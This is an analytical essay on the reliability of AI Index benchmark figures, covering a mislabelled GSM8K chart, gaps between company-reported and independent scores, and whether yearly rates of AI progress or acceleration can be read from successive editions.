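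The AI Index's numbers do not seem to be Precision@50. Each of the 50 questions is worth 2 percentage points, so the result has to be an even percentage, but the AI Index's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. Truong and colleagues explain in their caption that the numbers beside their bars are counts of invalid questions, and the same team's summary for Stanford AI Lab, *Fantastic Bugs*, describes them the same way. The team also reports a maximum Precision@50 of 84%, which is 42 out of 50. The AI Index staff almost certainly copied the counts and added percent signs.

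The table shows what the figures mean on this reading. The last column gives the confirmed invalid questions as a share of all questions in the benchmark. This share is a minimum because the experts reviewed only 50 questions from each benchmark.

| Benchmark | AI Index | Confirmed invalid, out of 50 | Precision@50 | Minimum share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 2% | 2 | 4% | 0.7% |
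| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 2% | 2 | 4% | 0.4% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 6% | 6 | 12% | 2.4% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 6% | 6 | 12% | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 9% | 9 | 18% | 0.2% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 23% | 23 | 46% | 2.3% |
| ThaiExam (exams in Thai) | 26% | 26 | 52% | 4.6% |
| MMLU, five other subjects | 31% | 31 | 62% | 5.5% |
| GSM8K | 42% | 42 | 84% | 4.2% |

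The GSM8K data allow a better estimate than the minimum. Earlier reviewers had found 88 of the 997 questions (8.8%) ambiguous or marked with a wrong answer, although Truong and colleagues also describe the share as about 5%. Their own expert found 16 more, which brings the total to about 10%, so the AI Index's figure is about four times too high.

The share is larger if it includes faults in the grading. Truong and colleagues checked the first 100 GSM8K questions as scored by the HELM test suite and counted about 30 as invalid. But 28 of those were grading faults, in which the software marked correct answers wrong. In one question, it marked "$7" correct and "$7.00" wrong. These faults are in HELM's grading software, not the questions, so a company that grades answers differently may not have them.

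The AI Index's own figures also cast doubt on the 42%. The 2024 edition reports a top score of 97% on GSM8K. A system can match a wrong answer key by chance or by memorising it, but a score of 97% would be very strange if two-fifths of the questions were broken.

Even an error rate of 5% to 10% can change how models rank on a saturated benchmark. When the earlier reviewers corrected GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1 moved from the third-lowest score to the second-highest among the models compared. One uncorrected question asks for the value of a $20,000 car that loses 21% a year for three years. The answer key subtracts $4,200 each year and gets $7,400. Depreciation of this kind is normally calculated on the remaining value, which gives about $9,861, but a model that answers this way loses the point. Better models can lose more points on such questions than weaker ones.

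The other benchmarks have different faults. One of MMLU's econometrics questions refers to "question 21", which the test does not include. Some medical questions ask about a missing photograph. In ThaiExam, software that converted printed pages into text misread the Thai numeral for seven as a three, which removed the correct answer from the options. Experts would need a long time to find such careless errors by hand in a test with thousands of questions, so the method's precision of up to 84% is useful. The chapter reports that figure correctly in the text beside the mislabelled chart.

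It is surprising that nobody caught the mistake. The technical chapter's acknowledgments include Sanmi Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, although they do not list who checked which chart. Stanford HAI had also published an article about the research, *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, in which Truong explains that more than eight in ten of the flagged questions had demonstrable flaws.

### How do company-reported scores hold up in independent tests?

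The errors in both headline figures arose either within the AI Index or when its findings were relayed to readers. Other problems start earlier, with the scores that companies report. The Index's staff assume these scores are accurate, so the Index's accuracy depends on how closely independent tests reproduce them.

The 2026 chapter, for example, gives two scores for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, and the staff do not point out the difference. The timeline of new models lists at least 77.2%, the figure in Anthropic's announcement. The chart where all models use the same agent software lists 71.4%. The difference of about 6 points is as large as the gap between first and tenth place in that chart. A company can reasonably report how its model performs with the software it was designed for, but a reader who compared Anthropic's number with a competitor's result from the common setup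 would get the ranking wrong.

The best-known case of a larger gap is the score of OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath. The 2025 edition took the figure, about 25%, from OpenAI's announcement. When Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, tested the released version in April 2025, it solved about 10%. OpenAI had used more computation for its highest figure, Epoch AI tested a somewhat different set of problems, and the released model was not the same as the announced one. OpenAI's original chart had also included a lower result, obtained with less computation, that was close to Epoch AI's.

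The 25% may therefore have been a true score for a system that the public could never use. This seriously limits its value in a yearly record, because the next model's gain looks much smaller measured from 25% than from 10%.

Accusations of contamination are harder to check. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, denied that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions and said it never would. He attributed the model's uneven performance to software that outside services had not yet set up properly. Either contamination or faulty setup can make a model do worse for users than in its developer's tests, and the criticism that Stanford HAI summarises does not show which was responsible. Meta's use of a specially adapted version on Arena is well documented, but it is not evidence that Meta trained on test answers.

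### Did the AI Index warn its readers?

The AI Index printed many of the necessary warnings. The 2026 chapter warns that independent tests sometimes give lower scores than companies report, that contamination can inflate results and that a good score does not guarantee usefulness. It also cites BetterBench, a Stanford project that checked 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices for designing, documenting and maintaining a test. Most of the 24 did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, as the 2025 edition had already noted. BetterBench also found large differences in quality between tests that the AI Index charts side by side. For example, it rated GPQA about twice as highly as MMLU.

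Most of the 24 benchmarks did not report statistical significance, which also matters for SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems, so a score of 76.8% has a margin of error of almost 4 points either way. The next two models in the chart, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, scored 75.8%, meaning each solved five fewer problems. The chapter fairly describes the leaders as tightly clustered.

The staff also gave enough detail that a reader who checks the sources can find their mistake in either headline figure in an afternoon. They kept the label "Precision@50" on the GSM8K chart, linked to the paper, and stated that the SWE-bench scores came from a single agent setup.

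But the warnings are mostly in the body of the chapter, while the numbers that get repeated are in the lists of highlights and takeaways. A journalist who reads only those lists will see the 42% without its axis label and "near 100%" without the 76.8%. Printing the raw score and the human score beside every relative score would have prevented the misunderstanding about SWE-bench Verified and added only a few words to the takeaway.

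## Can a yearly rate of progress be read from the reports?

The AI Index does not have enough comparable scores to give a single yearly rate of AI progress. Ten benchmarks have usable scores in at least three editions. Their median gain is 2.7 percentage points a year, or 23% of the remaining errors. But the gains range from almost nothing to 27 points, and the fastest are on the newest benchmarks. A clearer measure is how long tasks stayed hard after an edition presented them as hard, which was usually less than two years.

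### What are the rates for individual benchmarks?

The simplest rate is the rise in raw score divided by the number of years. Because this makes progress near the top of a test look small, the table also shows the share of remaining errors that the best systems removed each year:

yearly share removed = 1 − (errors left at the end ÷ errors left at the start)^(1 ÷ years)

The best score on VCR, a test about scenes from films, rose from 70.5 to 85.0 in four years. The gap to a perfect score shrank from 29.5 points to 15.0, an average of about 16% a year.

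| Benchmark | Editions | First score | Last score | Points a year | Share of errors removed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes (labelling street scenes) | 2022–2024 | 86.2 | 86.7 | 0.2 | 2% |
| VoxCeleb (matching voices to speakers) | 2021–2023 | 99.4 | 99.86 | 0.2 | 52% |
| SuperGLUE | 2021–2023 | 90.3 | 91.3 | 0.5 | 5% |
| ImageNet (top-1) | 2021–2024 | 90.2 | 92.4 | 0.7 | 8% |
| Kvasir-SEG (outlining growths in medical images) | 2022–2024 | 92.2 | 95.9 | 1.9 | 28% |
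| VCR | 2021–2025 | 70.5 | 85.0 | 3.6 | 16% |
| VQA | 2021–2023 | 76.4 | 84.3 | 4.0 | 18% |
| MMLU | 2023–2025 | 75.2 | 92.3 | 8.6 | 44% |
| MMMU | 2024–2026 | 59.4 | 88.2 | 14.4 | 46% |
| GPQA Diamond | 2024–2026 | 38.8 | 93.0 | 27.1 | 66% |

The earliest scores come from the *2021 AI Index Report* and Stanford HAI's *2022 AI Index Report* (2022). The last scores for Cityscapes, ImageNet and Kvasir-SEG are estimates calculated from the percentage improvements in the 2024 edition. Cityscapes and Kvasir-SEG measure how well two outlines overlap, so "errors" on these benchmarks means the shortfall from a perfect overlap. The table omits SWE-bench because its scores come from different sets of problems and test setups.

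No benchmark has a new score in all six editions. VCR comes closest, with five. SuperGLUE and VQA appear in every edition in some form, but since 2024 they have mainly been lines in the chart comparing AI with human performance.

### How much does the choice of measure matter?

VoxCeleb and Cityscapes tie for the slowest improvement in points, but VoxCeleb ranks second in the share of errors removed. GPQA Diamond improved more than 100 times as fast as VoxCeleb in points, but only about 1.3 times as fast in the share of errors removed.

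Face recognition is a similar case. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions, the lowest error rate on visa photos fell from 0.13% to 0.06%. The drop is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but it is more than half of the errors, or about 700 fewer failed matches per million photos. On photos taken in uncontrolled conditions, the lowest error rate was 2.97% in both editions, so even face recognition had no single rate of progress.

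Whether progress seems to be slowing can also depend on the measure. The yearly gain on MMMU, in points, fell by almost half between the 2025 and 2026 editions. But the best systems removed 46% of the remaining errors each time, so by that measure the pace did not change.

Neither measure is always the right one. The share of errors removed, for example, is sensitive to mistakes in the answer key. If the answer key were wrong for 5% of MMLU's questions and the systems answered those questions correctly, only 2.7 of the last 7.7 points of "error" would be real, and the yearly share removed would be 63% instead of 44%.

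The average also depends on how it is calculated. The median of the ten gains is 2.7 points a year. The mean is 6.1, but it falls to 3.8 without GPQA Diamond.

### Why is there no common rate?

A one-point gain does not represent the same amount of progress on every test, even when the tests are nearly identical. Kinetics-400 and Kinetics-700 both require a system to label the activity in a short video, but the first has 400 possible labels and the second has 700. According to Stanford HAI, the best scores on the two were 27.1 points apart in 2020 and about 7 points apart a year later, when one model led on both. The best score therefore rose about 20 points more on the harder version that year.

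The difference did not last into Stanford HAI's next edition, in which the best score had risen by 1.8 points on Kinetics-700 and 2.0 points on Kinetics-400.

Large early gains like this are common because researchers design new tests around tasks that current models fail. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles released in 2025, a preview version of Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 45.1%. By February 2026 a later version was the best system, with a score of 84.6%. The three benchmarks with the fastest gains in the table also entered the technical chapter late, in 2023 or 2024. The table therefore reflects the age of the tests at least as clearly as the speed of AI progress.

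The report usually drops older tests when their scores stop rising, which removes small gains from the record. SuperGLUE's rate would be 0.25 points a year instead of 0.5 if it included the two years up to the 2025 edition, when its top score did not change. Including the two SQuAD reading tests would add more near-zero gains.

Tests can also disappear from the reports while AI is still doing badly on them. ActivityNet requires systems to find when an activity happens in a long video. The best score rose from about 18% in 2016 to 44.7% in 2021, and Stanford HAI noted that the gains were getting smaller. The next edition's chapter does not include the test, so a reader cannot tell whether the task remained difficult.

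The sources of the scores also change. The VQA scores in the 2021 and 2022 editions come from a yearly competition, while the 84.3% in the 2023 edition comes from Papers with Code. The score rises by 4.5 points between the 2022 and 2023 editions. But judging by the improvement listed in the 2024 edition, the best score for 2021 may have been about 82.8%, which would make the real gain only 1.5 points.

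A change in setup can alter a model's score by as much as a year of progress. In the 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 43.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at its "High" setting and 72.9% in an entry labelled "Refine". The difference of almost 30 points is about as large as the year's gain on Humanity's Last Exam. The reported score for a named model can also change over time. When ClockBench was new, The Decoder reported 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the 2026 edition's chart shows 18.9% for that model.

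A yearly rate also depends on which dates are compared. MathArena tests models on newly released mathematics contests, and Stanford HAI reports that accuracy rose from about 83% in November 2025 to 97% in December. That gain of about 14 points in a month can't be converted to a yearly rate, because it would come to 168 points on a test with a maximum of 100%. A gain over one month mostly reflects which model was released, and in this case perhaps also which contest it was tested on.

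A yearly rate makes more sense for something with a natural unit. The 2026 edition gives one such rate, for the amount of text a model can take in at once, which has grown almost 30-fold a year since mid-2023. Text has a countable length, so "30 times as much" means the same for a short document as for a long one. But this rate measures only capacity, and a model that accepts a whole book may still misunderstand the book.

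### How long did hard tasks stay hard?

Another way to measure speed is to check when AI reached the human score, or came close to the maximum, on a task that an edition presented as difficult. This method needs no common unit. The table lists at least one such task from each edition.

| Edition | Task | Best AI score in that edition | Target | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Questions about images (VQA) | 76.4% | 80.8% (people) | By November 2021 or in 2022, depending on the source |
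| 2022 | Abductive inference (aNLI) | 91.9% | 92.9% (people) | 2022 |
| 2022 | Explaining scenes from films (VCR) | 72.0 | 85.0 (people) | July 2024 |
| 2023 | Planning with blocks (Blocksworld) | At most 5% | Near 100% | 2024, with ordinary wording |
| 2024 | Competition mathematics (MATH) | 84.3% | 90% (people) | 2024 |
| 2024 | Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 41.0% | 81.2% (experts, Diamond set) | December 2024 |
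| 2025 | Humanity's Last Exam | 8.8% | Near 100% | Not in 2025, when the best score was 38.3% |
| 2025 | FrontierMath | 2% in the highlights | Near 100% | September 2026, on its hardest tier |
| 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 31.3% | Near 100% | September 2026 |
| 2026 | Reading clocks (ClockBench) | 50.6% | 90.1% (people) | Not by March 2026 |
| 2026 | Simulated household chores (BEHAVIOR-1K) | 12.4% | Near 100% | Not in the 2025 competition |

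Eight of the eleven tasks have an end date. Seven of these stayed hard for less than two years after the editions were published in March or April. VCR lasted longest, at about 28 months. On abductive inference, AI passed the human score within nine months.

FrontierMath Tier 4 was the fastest benchmark to saturate. Stanford HAI wrote in April 2026 that the benchmark "is designed to stay difficult" and that the best models failed on about two problems in three. Five months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version of Tier 4, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). It also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The tier had come out 14 months earlier, in July 2025, when the best score was about 5%.

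The 2026 edition used two results to show AI's weaknesses, a ClockBench score from March 2026 and a household robot result from a 2025 competition. Given what happened on FrontierMath, neither is good evidence of what AI could do by the end of 2026.

By March 2026, the best score on clocks had risen to 50.6% from either 13% or 19%, depending on which of the two figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro is right. For household chores, the edition has results from only one competition, so it cannot show a trend.

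The measure favours short lifetimes. A task's lifetime is known only once the task has stopped being hard, so any average leaves out tasks that may stay hard for decades. If robots need another ten years to manage household chores, the list will look very different in 2036. Tasks that disappear from the report, such as ActivityNet, have no end date either.

Some tasks were also almost solved when the reports presented them as hard, so they would naturally be solved soon afterward. The 2022 edition called abductive inference a complex task that AI had not yet mastered, although AI was only 1 point behind people. In the 2024 edition, AI was less than 6 points behind people on competition mathematics.

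A test may also be easier than the task it represents, so the year models master the test may not be the year they master the task. In 2024, block-planning puzzles stopped being hard in their ordinary wording, but o1-preview still failed almost half of the puzzles with disguised wording.

Despite these biases, the lifetimes are useful for reading the reports. At the end of 2024, someone who cited that year's edition to argue that AI was far behind scientists on GPQA would have been wrong. When an edition uses a benchmark score to show a weakness, a reader should look for a newer score before relying on the claim.

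### Is progress accelerating?

In the 2026 edition's technical chapter, Stanford HAI says that the pace of improvement is "rapidly accelerating" in computer use and software engineering. The evidence for computer use is the rise in OSWorld scores, but a single gain gives only a rate of improvement and can't show whether that rate increased.

Even two gains can mislead because of the way test scores behave. Scores often follow an S-shaped curve, since a test has a few easy questions, many of medium difficulty and a few that are very hard. A simple version of the curve is:

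score = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(−skill))

If skill rises by 1 unit a year, from −3 to 3, the yearly scores are 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88% and 95%. The gains are 7, 15, 23, 23, 15 and 7 points. Progress seems to speed up and then slow down, although skill grows at a constant pace. A low score that suddenly starts rising quickly can therefore reflect steady progress.

The ten benchmarks in the first table allow a better test, because each has at least two successive gains. The next table shows the median gain between consecutive editions.

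| From one edition to the next | Benchmarks | Median gain in points | Median share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 to 2022 | 5 | 0.7 | 7% |
| 2022 to 2023 | 7 | 0.3 | 13% |
| 2023 to 2024 | 5 | 1.8 | 25% |
| 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 11.1 | 35% |
| 2025 to 2026 | 2 | 7.7 | 44% |

The share of errors removed, shown in the last column, rises at every step, but this is not strong evidence of acceleration because the first and last rows have no benchmarks in common. The early rows consist mostly of older tests of images, speech and English, while the last row contains only MMMU and GPQA Diamond.

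Following each benchmark separately removes this problem and most of the pattern. The ten benchmarks have 13 pairs of successive gains. Measured by the share of errors removed, the later gain was larger in six pairs, smaller in six and about the same in one. Measured in points, it was larger in five and smaller in eight. For the two benchmarks that reach the 2026 edition, the share of errors removed stayed level on MMMU and fell from 80% to 43% on GPQA Diamond. The editions' repeated scores therefore provide no clear evidence that AI progress accelerated. They don't rule it out either, because ten benchmarks are too few and several were close to their limits.

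VCR is the most interesting exception, because its progress sped up. Its yearly gains over three years were 1.5, 3.6 and 6.0 points, and the share of remaining errors removed each year rose from 5% to 13% to 25%. The S-shaped curve cannot explain this, because steady progress above 50% should produce shrinking gains. The acceleration came soon after the 2022 edition had described VCR improvements as increasingly marginal. But it occurred on only one test, between 2021 and 2023, well before the period that the 2026 edition covers.

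The clearest acceleration in the 2026 chapter is in driverless taxi rides. Rides with the Chinese service Apollo Go rose from 1.5 million in 2022 to 3 million, then 4 million, and then about 11 million in 2025. Rides are a natural unit to count, but they measure how widely a company deploys its cars, which depends on permits, money and demand as well as driving ability.

Progress on FrontierMath Tier 4 appears to have sped up after the edition came out. The best score rose by about 26 points from July to December 2025, or roughly 5 points a month, and then by 66 points in the next nine months, or more than 7 points a month. One way to correct for the S-shaped curve is to use the odds of success, meaning right answers divided by wrong ones, because steady progress on the curve above multiplies the odds by the same number every year. The Tier 4 odds grew by about 54% a month in the first period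 and 65% a month in the second. The second rate is still a little higher, but the starting score is approximate and Epoch AI revised the problems, so the two rates could easily be equal.

### What would a fair test of acceleration look like?

A fair test would follow many tasks over several years without starting again whenever a benchmark becomes too easy to measure further progress. The *2021 AI Index Report* included an early attempt. Christian Suttner, Geoff Sutcliffe and Raymond Perrault studied programs that prove theorems automatically, using a library of more than 23,000 logic problems. They calculated the share of problems that at least one program could solve in each year from 1997 to 2020, adjusting for changes in the set of problems.

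The chart could show changes in the pace of progress, which was strong from 2008 to 2013, surged again in 2014 and 2015, and then continued more slowly. But the method covered only one narrow kind of reasoning.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a much broader attempt. It combines many benchmarks, so new, harder tests can separate the leading models when older ones no longer do. In a September 2026 analysis, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The AI Index provides no such yearly rate. Epoch AI's figure still depends on which benchmarks it includes and how it combines them, and it covers only what benchmarks can measure.

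The index supports the 2026 edition's claim that AI had not reached a plateau, but not the claim that it was accelerating. A rise of 14 points every year is a constant rate, and the period beginning in September 2024 includes all of 2025, the main year the edition covers.

The most recent gains have been faster. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 points, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra, which had been available since September. At 14 points a year, the record would have risen by 2 or 3 points in that time. Epoch AI judged that the new score was above the earlier trend, and reported a week later that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly matched it. A fluke is less likely when two companies reach the same level, but new models arrive at irregular intervals, so the record naturally moves in jumps.

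A full year of data would give better evidence of whether progress is accelerating. If the pace stays at 14 points a year, the best score in November 2027 will be about 188, or slightly lower because the count starts from an unusually high point. Scores well above 188 from more than one company would be good evidence of acceleration. If the best score is close to 188, AI will still have improved quickly, but at about the same speed as before.
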